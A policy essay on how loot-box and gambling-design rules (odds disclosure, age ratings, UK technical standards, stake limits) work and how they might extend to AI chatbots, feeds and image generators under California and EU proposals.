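Complete gacha was expensive because the last items in a set took the most draws to get. If a set has ten equally likely items, a player needs 29 draws on average to complete it. The first five items take between six and seven of those draws, and the last one takes ten. Players therefore feel close to the prize long before they have paid most of the cost. Japan's rule was easy to apply because officials could recognise the design from the game's description of the prize.

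Brazil has gone further for minors. Its child safety law bans "reward boxes", defined as random virtual items or advantages that players pay for without knowing the contents (*Loot Boxes and Skins Gambling Face Regulatory Scrutiny*). The ban took effect in March 2026 and covers games aimed at minors or likely to be played by them. It applies whether or not players can sell the prize, so it avoids the gap in most gambling laws. No one appears to have studied compliance yet. The European Commission's draft Digital Fairness Act, which covers "paid-for variable reward systems", would also stop games from selling loot boxes to under-18s. It is not yet law (Petrov, 2026, *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*).

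### Publishing the odds

A government can make companies publish the odds of loot boxes instead of banning them. China did this from May 2017. It repealed the rule in 2019, but regulators still enforce disclosure through general consumer law. In January 2023, a regulator in Shanghai fined one company 10,000 yuan, about $1,500, for leaving out the odds.

Xiao and colleagues examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in China in June 2020. Of the 91 that contained loot boxes, 87 (95.6%) published the odds. Only five of the 91 (5.5%) showed the odds automatically on the purchase page. Another 35 published them only on their websites, often in a news post listed far below newer ones. One game gave its odds only to players who asked its customer support bot in English. The 95.6% figure may be too high, because the researchers checked only one loot box per game, and one game had 433 types.

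South Korea began with industry self-regulation. The industry's monitor reported compliance of over 90% and published a list of offenders every month, but *Dota 2* stayed on the list for more than five years. In January 2024, the country's Fair Trade Commission fined the games company Nexon 11.6 billion won, about $8.9 million, for deliberately publishing false odds in *Maple Story*. A law requiring companies to disclose the odds of each reward took effect that March. Xiao and Park then found loot boxes in 90 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games, and 76 of those 90 (84.4%) disclosed odds.

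The figures for different countries are not directly comparable, because some researchers checked one loot box per game and others checked every one they found:

| Country and year | Basis for the rule | Games with loot boxes that disclosed odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China, 2020 | Law | 95.6%, for the one loot box checked |
| South Korea, 2024 | Law | 84.4% |
| UK, 2021 | Apple's rules for its app store | 64% |
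| UK, 2024 | Industry code | 8.6%, for every loot box found |

The UK figure fell at least partly because the standard was stricter. The overall pattern still suggests that companies disclose more often when the law requires it, though a legal requirement does not guarantee good compliance. *Warning! Poor Compliance with Loot Box Probability Disclosure and Warning Regulations* (Huang, Xiao and Xiong, 2026) reports poor compliance in Taiwan, where disclosure is also compulsory.

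The South Korean law has two weaknesses. First, its maximum fine is 20 million won, about $14,500, and applies only if a company disobeys an order to correct its odds. The Nexon fine, under consumer law, was 580 times as large. Shin & Kim's *South Korea is Expected to Tighten its Loot Box Probability Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that punitive damages have been available since August 2025. Second, a company must publish the odds if players have to buy a ticket to enter a dungeon that gives random rewards, but official guidance exempts it if players get a few free entries and can pay for more. Xiao points out that companies could easily redesign their games to qualify for this exemption.

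Very little evidence shows whether publishing the odds changes spending. The best evidence is a survey of Chinese players, *Opening Pandora's Loot Box*, in which 19.3% of buyers who had seen the odds said they bought fewer loot boxes as a result. About 10% spent more, according to Xiao and Park, and most reported no change. If the two groups had spent similar amounts before and each changed its spending by 30%, total spending would have fallen by only about 3%. The survey also relies on players' own accounts of why they changed. A randomised test of showing players the odds would be better evidence, but no company appears to have published one.

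### What a percentage leaves out

The odds of a single draw do not tell players how much they are likely to spend, because most people who want a particular item draw repeatedly. If each draw has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n draws is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here are the results for a 1% chance at $2 a draw:

| Draws | Cost | Chance of getting the item | Chance of getting nothing |
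| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $20 | 10% | 90% |
| 69 | $138 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | $200 | 63% | 37% |
| 230 | $460 | 90% | 10% |
| 459 | $918 | 99% | 1% |

A player who reads "1%" might reasonably budget for 100 draws, but 37% of players who do so will finish without the item. A player needs 230 draws for a 90% chance of getting it. Real odds can be far worse. *What are the odds?* found a reward with a 0.0008% chance, or 1 in 125,000, in a loot box that cost £2.50. Getting that reward would cost £312,500 on average, and someone who spent £2,500 would have a 0.8% chance of winning it.

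Companies can also publish odds for a whole category of items instead of the particular item a player wants. Many games, for example, give the odds of getting any "legendary" item. If that chance is 1% and there are 20 equally likely legendary items, a player who wants a particular one has a 0.05% chance per draw and needs about 4,600 draws for a 90% chance of getting it. South Korea's requirement to publish odds for each reward deals with this problem.

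Many games also have a pity timer, which raises the odds after a run of failures. Of the 91 Chinese games with loot boxes, 60 disclosed one. If a game offers a 1% chance per draw and guarantees the item on the 90th, the average player needs about 60 draws instead of 100. But 41% of players will still have nothing after 89 draws, and a player who has failed 80 times knows that at most ten more draws will bring the item. The belief that a win is due after a run of losses, normally the gambler's fallacy, is correct in such a game. A pity timer therefore caps the cost of one item, but it also gives people a good reason to keep drawing.

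A game could also lower a player's odds. Xiao and colleagues describe industry patents for systems that would do this once a player's past purchases suggested that they would spend heavily to get a rare item. They did not know of any game that used such a system. The closest example they found was a game that limited players to two top rewards per ten draws. At the stated odds of 0.5% per draw, a player would otherwise get three or more only about once in 68,000 sets of ten draws, so the limit would almost never have changed what a player received.

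A more useful label would show how much players would have to spend for a 90% chance of getting the item they want. The calculation would have to include any pity timer. Nobody has shown that such a label would reduce spending, but players could compare the figure with their budget.

### Age ratings and self-regulation

Since September 2024, Australia has rated new games with paid loot boxes at least M, meaning they are not recommended for under-15s. The rating is advisory, so shops can still sell these games to younger children. Games with simulated gambling get an R 18+ rating, which legally restricts them to adults. Australia's definition of paid loot boxes covers any chance-based digital goods or services that players can buy within a game. This is broad enough to include random rewards that arrive long after the payment.

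In June 2026, PEGI, the body that rates games in most of Europe, introduced a default rating of 16 for new games with paid random items. In October, it began raising the ratings of existing games, including *EA Sports FC* and *Pokémon Go*, according to VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026). Even when no purchase is involved, PEGI now gives at least a 7 to games that reward players for returning, for instance with daily quests, and at least a 12 to games that punish them for staying away.

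A rating helps only if parents act on it or something checks the player's age. In China, companies verify players' ages through the national identity system, but children still get around the checks, as Xiao notes. Few countries have such a system.

The British government decided in 2022 not to legislate and asked the industry to regulate itself. In July 2023 the trade body Ukie published 11 principles and gave companies a year to comply. Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, tested three of the principles on the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games before and after the deadline. When a game asked for the player's age, they answered as a 17-year-old. Among games with loot boxes, none sought a parent's consent before allowing purchases, 23.5% disclosed that they contained loot boxes, and 8.6% gave odds for every loot box the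 researchers found.

The researchers reported offenders to Ukie and Apple, but every game that had broken the rules before the deadline was still breaking them months later. They had also invited the government and Ukie to state in advance how they would interpret the results, but both refused, according to the Royal Society (2025).

On 4 December 2026, the government published its own study of nearly 2,500 children and over 2,300 parents. DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) reports that 45% of the children surveyed had paid for loot boxes, and that a third of parents lacked a basic understanding of them. DCMS, the department responsible for the games industry, concluded that current protections had not been fully effective.

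According to Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026), the 45% figure covers children aged 11 to 17 who had spent money in the past year on loot boxes, other random rewards or premium currency (virtual money for use in a game). A child who bought currency and spent it on an outfit at a fixed price would apparently count. The sample also came from schools that were convenient to survey, so it may not represent the country. An earlier Gambling Commission survey found that 22.9% of 11- to 16-year-olds had paid for loot boxes, but the two surveys used different definitions, so the figures do not show that the share doubled.

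PUBLIC's *Lootboxes* (2026), from the company that ran the study, reports that far fewer parents acknowledged loot box purchases than children reported making them. Of the children who had paid, 77.9% said they used their own money, which may partly explain the gap. Yet 83.8% of parents knew of some form of adult approval for spending, which means many had heard of the controls without knowing about their children's purchases. The researchers also played 20 popular games. Eight were mobile games with paid loot boxes, and only two of those disclosed odds for every loot box the researchers found. The fieldwork ended in April 2025, so the study cannot show whether PEGI's new ratings have helped.

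The government responded with a four-point plan: better age checks, greater awareness of the risks, clearer information, and monitoring and reporting. Ukie will lead the work, even though companies largely ignored its earlier principles. The monitoring is the most promising part, if someone other than Ukie can see the data. *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the plan is due in late January 2027 and that the government will consider legislation if progress is slow.

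### Enforcement by lawsuit

The United States has no federal loot box law, so regulators use older laws. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a $20 million settlement with HoYoverse, the company behind *Genshin Impact*. The case was about sales to minors, according to KoreaGameDesk, but the FTC also alleged that the company had misled players about the odds and real cost of rare prizes. Players had to convert one virtual currency into another before they could draw for a prize, which made the price in dollars hard to work out. The settlement requires the company to get a parent's consent before selling loot boxes to under-16s, and to disclose the odds and exchange rates.

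State gambling laws could have a larger effect. In February 2026, New York's attorney general sued Valve, which owns Steam and makes *Counter-Strike 2*, alleging that its loot boxes are illegal gambling. Because players can sell their prizes on Valve's own marketplace, the state's argument that the prizes are worth money is much stronger than it would be against a game whose items stay in one account. A victory for New York would therefore not affect most loot boxes. Private lawsuits in the United States have had mixed results.

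Enforcement may work best at the level of the app store. *Failing to protect the online consumer* (2025) found poor compliance with Dutch consumer law overall but perfect compliance with one requirement. It suggests that companies met this requirement because regulators had actively enforced it and Apple had built it into its platform, which left them little to do.

### The link with problem gambling

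People who spend more on loot boxes tend to report more gambling problems. According to the law firm Wiggin, a review for the British government found this association in 15 studies, with signs that it grows with spending. The link is moderate at most. A 2021 meta-analysis by Garea and colleagues put the average correlation at about 0.26, so differences in loot box spending account for roughly 7% of the variation in people's gambling problems. But the University of York reports that in a study of over 7,000 gamers, problem gambling was more closely linked to loot box spending than to alcohol dependency or major drug problems. *Opening Pandora's Loot Box* found a weak link among players in mainland China, perhaps because most gambling is illegal there.

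Researchers disagree about what causes the link between loot boxes and gambling. Loot boxes may be a gateway to gambling, or another outlet for people who already have gambling problems. A trait such as impulsiveness could also cause both loot box buying and gambling. Xiao and Park cite studies in which young people who had bought loot boxes were more likely to gamble six months later. That fits the gateway explanation but does not rule out the others. For example, an impulsive 16-year-old can buy loot boxes straight away but may have to wait until they are old enough to place a bet.

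The answer affects which rule would help most. If loot boxes lead teenagers into gambling, keeping minors away from loot boxes could prevent problems years later. If they mainly attract existing problem gamblers, many of whom are adults, an age limit would do little for those adults and a spending limit would do more. If Belgium had enforced its ban effectively, researchers could have gathered evidence by comparing later gambling there with gambling in neighbouring countries.

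A government can act on overspending without settling this question first. In one popular Chinese game, the top 1% of spenders provided 26.3% of loot box revenue. Some of them may be rich and happy with their purchases, and researchers cannot tell them from people who regret their spending by using spending records alone. Companies have mostly not shared these records with researchers, who have to rely on what players remember spending.

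### What each rule takes for granted

Each of these rules assumes something about the product, and many AI products do not fit those assumptions.

| Rule | What it presupposes | An example outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling law | A stake, chance and usually a prize worth money | A companion chatbot's affection |
| Published odds | A table of odds that the company fixes in advance | A feed whose odds change with the user |
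| Parental consent to purchases | A payment that a parent can block | A free video app |
| Age rating | Features that stay the same after rating, and some check on age | A chatbot whose behaviour changes with each update |
| Brazil's ban | A random item that players buy in a game | Paid attempts at an image generator |

The image generator comes closest to a loot box, because the customer pays for each attempt without knowing what will come out. But the odds of success depend on the request. A company could publish a true average of 1 in 5 when the chance was 1 in 2 for a landscape and 1 in 20 for a group portrait with readable name badges. That disclosure would count as accurate under a rule written for loot boxes, but someone who wanted the portrait would need 45 attempts for a 90% chance of success, not the 11 that the average implies.

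PEGI rates games for features that reward people for returning or punish them for staying away, whether or not the features involve a purchase or have known odds. A rater must be able to identify the feature by inspecting the game. Anyone who plays can see a daily quest, but if a system learned to show better videos to people who are about to leave, that pattern would appear only in the company's logs.

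## What gambling regulation adds: rules on the design of the game

Most loot box rules cover who may buy a random reward or what the seller must disclose. Gambling regulators also control how the game itself may work. Britain's Gambling Commission, which licenses most commercial gambling in the country, sets detailed rules for online games in its *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021), which it has updated several times since. Each numbered requirement, such as 7A, comes with guidance. According to the introduction, companies must meet the requirement to comply with their licence, but may depart from the guidance if they can show that another method is reasonable and similarly effective. These rules don't cover loot boxes, feeds or chatbots because British law doesn't treat them as gambling.

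### Odds that do not respond to the player

Under Requirement 7A, a company must be able to show statistically that its results are random. It may not offer a "compensated game", which adapts the odds of winning to what the game has already paid out or taken in.

Suppose a slot game should return 90% of stakes on average, but has so far taken £1,000 and paid out £700. A compensated game would raise the odds of winning until its overall return reached 90%, while a random game would keep the same odds. In the random game, the early shortfall matters less as people play more. After another £100,000 of stakes at a 90% return, the random game's overall return would be 89.8%.

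The guidance also rules out changing the probabilities during play, whether automatically or manually. A casino therefore couldn't improve the odds for a customer who seemed about to leave, even if the change didn't depend on past payouts. A loot box's pity timer would probably break the rule too, although it works in the player's favour.

Requirement 7D prohibits companies from changing the rules, payouts or probabilities of a game while people can play it, unless the rules already describe the change. To introduce new odds, a company should take the game offline and then display a notice such as "new odds". It can't reserve a right to change the rules whenever it likes. Jackpots can still grow and bonus rounds can have their own odds, as long as players can find out how they work.

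Requirement 7C prohibits designs that mislead players about likely results. A simulated coin must land heads half the time, and a game may not replace one losing result with another that looks closer to a win. Near misses that arise by chance are allowed. On three reels with ten equally likely symbols each, exactly two cherries should appear on 2.7% of spins. A game that showed them on 10% of spins would be manufacturing near misses. A regulator can enforce the requirement without proving that near misses keep people playing, which is useful because the evidence for that is weak.

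These three requirements cover casino games, bingo, lotteries and bets on simulated events, but not bets on real matches. They would not stop a bookmaker's app from recommending a parlay to everyone who opened it.

### Speed, celebrations and running totals

A game with honest, fixed odds can still take money very quickly. The average loss per hour is:

stake × share kept × (3,600 ÷ seconds per game)

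The legal minimum game cycle is 2.5 seconds for online slots (14D) and 5 seconds for other online casino games, such as roulette (14G), except poker between players. At £1 a spin and a 90% return to player, a 2.5-second cycle allows 1,440 spins an hour and costs the player £144 on average, compared with 720 spins and £72 for a 5-second cycle.

Few people play at full speed for an hour. According to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026), the average online slots session in early 2026 had 124 spins and lasted 15 minutes, or about one spin every seven seconds. The average loss was £3.82. A minimum cycle therefore mainly affects the fastest players. Someone who plays until £50 is gone still loses £50, but at £1 a spin the money would last about 42 minutes on average instead of 21, which gives them longer to change their mind.

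Other requirements deal with features that speed up play or obscure its cost:

| Requirement | What it means for an online casino game |
| --- | --- |
| 2E | The screen shows the player's total winnings minus losses since the session began |
| 8A | No autoplay: the player must start each game individually |
| 13B and 13C | The screen shows the time elapsed, and players can set reminders that they have to acknowledge |
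| 14A | No encouragement to chase losses, raise the stake or carry on after deciding to stop |
| 14B | Players who ask to withdraw money can't cancel the request and gamble with it |
| 14C | No feature that helps people play several games at once |
| 14E | No "turbo" or "slam stop" button that brings the result sooner |
| 14F | No celebration when the game returns the stake or less |

Requirement 14F addresses losses disguised as wins. The game may show the amount returned and play a brief sound, but it must not celebrate the result. To explain this decision, the Gambling Commission cited research on players' physical and psychological reactions to such losses. It also worried that signalling wins more often than they occur could put people in a "hot state" associated with harm. The running total under 2E also helps, because players who have miscounted their wins can check the balance.

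Several of these rules first applied to slots. The *Summer 2023 consultation on proposed changes* (2023) led the Gambling Commission to extend them to other online casino games from 17 January 2025 and to add the 5-second minimum. In January 2026, a correction to the Commission's *RTS 14* changed "slots games" to "games" in requirement 14C. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*, reports that new physical machines in one category will need time and loss limits and a running total, and will not be allowed a turbo button. Existing machines are exempt.

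Requirement 14A has the closest parallel in chatbots. Its guidance gives the example of offering a free game to someone who has chosen to leave. Companion apps do much the same when they answer a goodbye by hinting that there is more to say, but no gambling licence applies to them.

### The 2025 stake limits

Until 2025, British law set no maximum stake for online slots. A player staking £20 every 2.5 seconds on a game that returns 90% of stakes would lose £2,880 an hour on average. In April 2025 the government capped stakes at £5, which reduces that loss to £720. In May it set a £2 cap for people aged 18 to 24, which reduces their loss to £288.

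DCMS's *Government response to consultation* (2024) gives the reasons. Of those who answered the question about the limit for all adults, 44% chose £2 and 7% chose £5. The government preferred £5 because it expected that limit to cause less disruption for people who were not being harmed and fewer unintended consequences. It set the lower limit for young adults because evidence linked them to higher rates of harm.

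The £5 limit directly affects very little play. In the year to March 2023, stakes above £5 made up 0.06% of spins, and 0.7% of players aged 25 and over staked more than £5 on most of their spins. Customers whom companies scored as high-risk were overrepresented among people with high stakes, but they mostly played at low stakes. The limit can prevent very fast losses, but it does not change most of the play by people at risk.

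Official figures for January to March 2026, compared with the same months a year earlier, show the market before and after the limits:

| Online slots | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spins per session | 136 | 124 |
| Players' loss per session | £4.01 | £3.82 |
| Share of sessions over an hour | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Average session | 17 minutes | 15 minutes |

Some companies changed how they measure sessions during the year, which could account for part of the improvement in these figures. The totals don't depend on how sessions are measured, and they look worse. Companies' revenue from slots rose by 12% to £773 million, while the number of spins rose by only 7%. The average loss per spin therefore rose by about 5%, to 3.1p, even though the highest stakes were no longer available. Active accounts rose by 6%, so revenue per account grew too. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*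 (Tupikova, 2026) reports a 14.8% rise in online casino revenue for the whole financial year.

None of this shows that the limits failed. They were meant to prevent runaway losses, and market growth could hide a fall in such losses among a few people. There is also no comparison group of similar players without a limit.

A better answer should come from the National Centre for Social Research, which is evaluating the limits and several other measures for the government and the Commission. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Evaluation update*, said the report would come out by the end of 2026, but it does not appear to have been published by early December. DCMS's *Gambling Act Review evaluation plan* warns that changes will be hard to attribute to any one measure, because the review produced more than 60 proposals with overlapping effects. The plan includes methods that could help, such as comparing people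 on either side of a cut-off. The two stake limits create a cut-off at age 25, where people just above and below it are much alike but face different maximum stakes.

### How a laboratory certifies a game

An independent laboratory must test a new online casino game before a company can release it. The Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021) describes the process. The laboratory analyses the output of the random number generator, checks how the software turns those numbers into symbols or cards, reads the source code and verifies the mathematics against the rules shown to players. It then runs the game automatically for a very large number of rounds to see whether the actual return matches the expected one. Testers also play the game by hand and can force rare results, such as a jackpot.

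The number of rounds depends on how much the payouts vary. Suppose the payout on a £1 spin has a standard deviation of £10, because a few spins win a lot and most win nothing. To measure the return to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the laboratory needs:

n = (1.96 × 10 ÷ 0.001)² ≈ 384 million spins

A computer can do this because every spin uses the same odds. Once the game is live, the company must keep comparing the game's actual return with the advertised one. Even after a million real spins, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, so monitoring can catch a serious fault but might miss a small one. The Commission also warns against pooling too much data, because a fault only in the mobile version could disappear in the overall average.

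Personalised odds would make this kind of check almost impossible, because the company couldn't pool spins from players with different odds. An estimate from one player's 2,000 spins would have a margin of error of about 44 percentage points, too wide to tell a 90% return from a 70% one. A laboratory could still inspect the rule that sets the odds, but if a trained model sets them, there may be no readable rule.

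Frequent updates cause a different problem, because the Commission requires outside retesting of any change that may affect fairness. In one of its examples, programmers changed how the software assembled the symbols only to make a game run faster, but the game still had to go back to a laboratory. By that standard, a recommender that a company retrains every night would need a new test every night. Companies can release minor changes, such as a new colour for a character's hat, without retesting if they undergo an annual audit. *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling*, an official review of the policy's costs, reports that companies preferred this to frequent outside tests.

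A slot game also has a pay table, from which the laboratory can calculate exactly what the game should do. A video feed has no stated chance of showing a good video, so a tester would have nothing to compare its behaviour with unless the company first wrote a standard.

Certification laboratories check randomness and whether the game follows its own rules. But under the 2021 testing strategy, companies do their own testing for requirement 7D on changing odds and the 14-series on responsible design. These requirements include the rules against encouraging people to chase losses or keep playing, which matter most for a system with an engagement objective.

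### What players make of "90% return to player"

Under requirement 3C, players must be able to find out their chances before they gamble. The company can give the return to player, the house edge (the share of stakes that the game keeps) or the probability of each win. It may put the figure on a help page.

A game with a "90% return to player" keeps an average of 10p of every £1 staked, including winnings that are staked again. At £1 a spin, the average loss is £50 after 500 spins, which take about 21 minutes at the fastest legal speed. Someone who reads the figure might think that if they bring £100, they will go home with about £90. That is true on average if they stake each pound once, but most people stake their winnings again.

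The average return can also be higher than what most players get back. Suppose 20 of the 90 percentage points come from a jackpot won on one spin in 100,000. Most players will never win it, and as a group they get back about 70% of what they stake, even though the 90% on the label is accurate for the game as a whole.

The house edge expresses the average payout as a loss. Newall, Walasek and Ludvig (2020), in *Equivalent Gambling Warning Labels Are Perceived Differently*, showed some British gamblers a label giving the average payout as 90% and others a label saying that the game keeps 10% of the money bet. People who saw the second label thought they had less chance of winning, and more of them understood what the label meant. A regulator could make labels clearer at almost no cost by requiring the house edge. But the experiment measured only beliefs, and the university students who learned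 the mathematics of gambling understood it better without gambling less. Neither label shows how much an hour of play will cost, which may be what players most need to know.

Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Research Says Available Information Is Not Informed Choice*, reports that research for the Commission found a gap between having information available and feeling informed. A company can satisfy requirement 3C by putting a correct percentage on a help page that hardly anyone opens.

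### Finding customers at risk

British rules also require online gambling companies to look out for individual customers. The simplest protections are those that customers set up themselves. Under the requirements in group 12, a company must prompt new customers to set a financial limit, and setting one must be the default choice. Customers can lower the limit immediately, but to raise it they must wait at least 24 hours and then confirm the request, so someone in the middle of a losing session can't immediately remove it. People who want to stop altogether can register with GamStop, a free scheme that blocks them from all online gambling companies licensed in Great Britain, but not from unlicensed sites.

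Other checks apply whether or not the customer asks for help. Since February 2025, companies have had to search public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, once someone's deposits exceed their withdrawals by £150 in 30 days. A player losing £144 an hour would reach that threshold in just over an hour. The Commission has also piloted fuller assessments using credit reference data. *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (Dawson, 2026) reports that the Commission will introduce them in stages for the highest-spending online customers.

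Companies also use algorithms to look for harm in betting records. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) points out that the digital environments that encourage addictive behaviour also record it in detail. In one of the better tests of such a tool, *Using Machine Learning to Retrospectively Predict Self-Reported Gambling Problems in Quebec* (Murch and colleagues, 2023) linked the betting records of 9,145 customers of a state-owned gambling site to their answers on a standard questionnaire about gambling problems. Given one customer at high risk and one who was not, the best model scored the high-risk customer higher about 83% of the time.

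That is far better than chance, but most of the people such a model flags may still be fine. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers and 2% of them are at high risk. It sets the threshold so that the model catches 60% of the high-risk customers and wrongly flags 15% of the others, which is roughly what a model of this accuracy could achieve:

- 1,200 of the 2,000 high-risk customers get a flag, and 800 do not.
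- 14,700 of the other 98,000 customers also get a flag.

Only about one flagged customer in thirteen is at high risk. A short message or a pause in marketing is a sensible response to a flag because it does little harm to the other twelve. Closing the account would need better evidence, for example from a conversation with the customer.

In practice, companies mostly send automated messages. The largest online gambling companies recorded 5.2 million customer interactions in the first three months of 2026, up 32% on a year earlier, while direct contact fell by 9%. The Commission attributes some of the increase in automated messages to changes in companies' detection algorithms. Its figures don't measure whether anyone gambled less after receiving a message.

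### Using the same data to sell

A model that can find customers who are losing control can also find customers who will spend a lot if offered a bonus. The two groups overlap because heavy losses, frequent deposits and late-night play are signs of both harm and a profitable customer. If developers reward a marketing model for revenue, it can learn this pattern from the same records without access to the harm score, and might offer free bets to someone who is trying to quit.

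Britain's code on customer interaction is meant to separate the two uses. Online companies must stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm and must not let them take up new bonuses. But each company decides what counts as a strong sign, which weakens the rule. If the company in the example raised its threshold so that it flagged 20% of high-risk customers instead of 60%, it could keep sending offers to another 800 of them.

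Companies can fairly object that a complete ban on tracking would stop them from spotting customers in trouble. That justifies collecting data to protect customers, but not using it to choose who gets a free bet. A regulator could allow the first use and forbid the second.

Respondents to the consultation on stake limits raised the further objection that people who find licensed sites too restrictive may move to illegal ones, where nobody checks on them. This is a serious concern for limits that customers notice and dislike. It is a much weaker defence of targeted bonuses, because few people would switch to an illegal site just because a licensed one had stopped sending them offers.

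The separation is also fairly easy to check from inside a company. An assessor can take everyone who crossed the harm threshold last month and check that they received no offers in the following week. The assessor should then look at customers just below the threshold, who are nearly as likely to be in trouble. If they receive more offers than other customers who bet similar amounts, the company may be using signs of harm to decide whom to sell to.

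## Writing a rule for AI products

Gambling licences don't cover companion chatbots, video feeds or image generators, so a government that wants to limit how these products use chance has to write a new rule. Lawmakers in California and Brussels have already drafted such rules. The hard part has been defining the problem in a way that doesn't also cover ordinary conversation.

### California's clause on unpredictable rewards

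The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) analyses an early version of State Senator Steve Padilla's bill on companion chatbots. This version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", or from encouraging people to use them more. The quoted words describe variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules, respectively. Operators would have had to pay for regular outside audits, and injured users could have sued for at least $1,000 per violation.

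The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the clause, arguing that other digital products had long used variable rewards to increase engagement, often harming mental health. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed it as a blanket restriction on speech.

The Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 5. The clause was still in the bill on 8 July 2025, the date of *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee read the clause as covering "emotional cues" as well as rewards, and gave the example of a chatbot that sends an unsolicited "I miss you".

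SB 243 became law later that year without the clause. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) lists the remaining requirements, which do not include the outside audits. Operators must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and, every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

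The 2026 analysis gives no reason for the removal. In the two earlier analyses, only EFF objected directly to the clause. Its objection may not explain the removal, because EFF was no longer a registered opponent in July, when the clause was still in the bill. The trade groups that opposed the bill in July complained about its definition of a companion chatbot, the cost of reports and audits, and private lawsuits. The objections the committee quotes from them do not mention unpredictable rewards.

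The 5 January 2026 version of SB 300, Padilla's follow-up bill, tightens the rules on sexually explicit material for minors but does not restore the clause.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would cover

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add new rules for digital products. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that any breach of the new rules would automatically count as unfair. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases it handles itself. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

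The proposal treats paid and unpaid rewards differently. It would stop games from selling "paid-for variable reward systems", which include loot boxes, to under-18s. A draft that leaked shortly before publication also required games to publish the odds of paid random rewards, according to CriticalPixel's *EU Draft Would Switch Off Loot Boxes for Minors* (2026), and let players of any age switch off loot boxes, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026).

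A companion chatbot's affection would mostly fall outside these rules because nobody pays for it separately. A user with a $10 monthly subscription pays the same whether or not the chatbot says something wonderful. If the company sold a pack of five "mystery messages" for $3, that would be much closer to a loot box, though rules written for games might still not apply.

Unpaid rewards come under Article 17, on addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that the article covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. Under the proposal, continuing to use a service can also be a commercial decision, so a product is not exempt just because it is free. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the leaked draft, describes the AI part as covering systems that use simulated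 human relationships to prolong interaction, a description that fits many companion chatbots.

However, the main remedy in Article 17 is an off switch, which suits some features much better than others. Switching off autoplay, for example, makes a user tap "next" between videos but doesn't change their order, so the feed's ranking model can still save good videos for when the user is about to leave.

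Other parts of the proposal could cover the same conduct. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers", and a blacklist of ten practices includes fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Depending on the final wording, the item on repeated attempts might cover a chatbot that keeps urging a user to stay after they have said goodnight. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether a company could defend a manipulative feature by saying that users can turn it off, and wants the text to rule out that defence.

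The proposal would also change the test for vulnerable consumers to refer to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgment. A bereaved user would probably qualify, but someone who is lonely on a Sunday evening might not, even though a message from an AI companion could be most effective then.

### Other rules in Europe and China

The Commission published the proposed EU KIDS Act, which deals with AI companions more directly, on 17 September 2026. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that providers of companions accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty also applies to general chatbots. It doesn't depend on a purchase, a prize or known odds, so it avoids most of the gaps in loot box law. But Roeingh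 asks how a provider can test for a harm that may take months to emerge, and how to distinguish engagement from dependency, which a company could reasonably ask before deciding what to build.

The EU's AI Act already bans some manipulation for users of all ages. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* points out that the technique must cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm, which is a high threshold for addictive design. An AI companion that kept someone chatting for an extra ten minutes a day would probably not meet it, but one that led them to give up their friends might. The ban therefore applies to severe cases and gives little guidance on ordinary product decisions.

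The Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced the most important test case on addictive design. In February 2026, two years after opening proceedings against TikTok, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the act. It said that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. The finding is not final, and TikTok has a right to reply. The case rests on a duty to assess and reduce risks, so the Commission does not need to show that TikTok's feed follows a particular reward schedule.

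Article 28 of the DSA also requires platforms accessible to minors to protect minors' privacy, safety and security, but exempts micro and small enterprises (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The DSA's platform rules apply to services that publish their users' content, so a companion app in which each person talks privately to a chatbot may not count as a platform.

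China's internet regulator took a broader approach in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred providers of emotional companionship from obstructing users who wanted to leave. That last rule covers the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, and an inspector could check compliance by trying to log off. The ban on design goals is harder to enforce when a system learns to induce dependence without anyone writing it down as a goal.

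### An app to test the wording on

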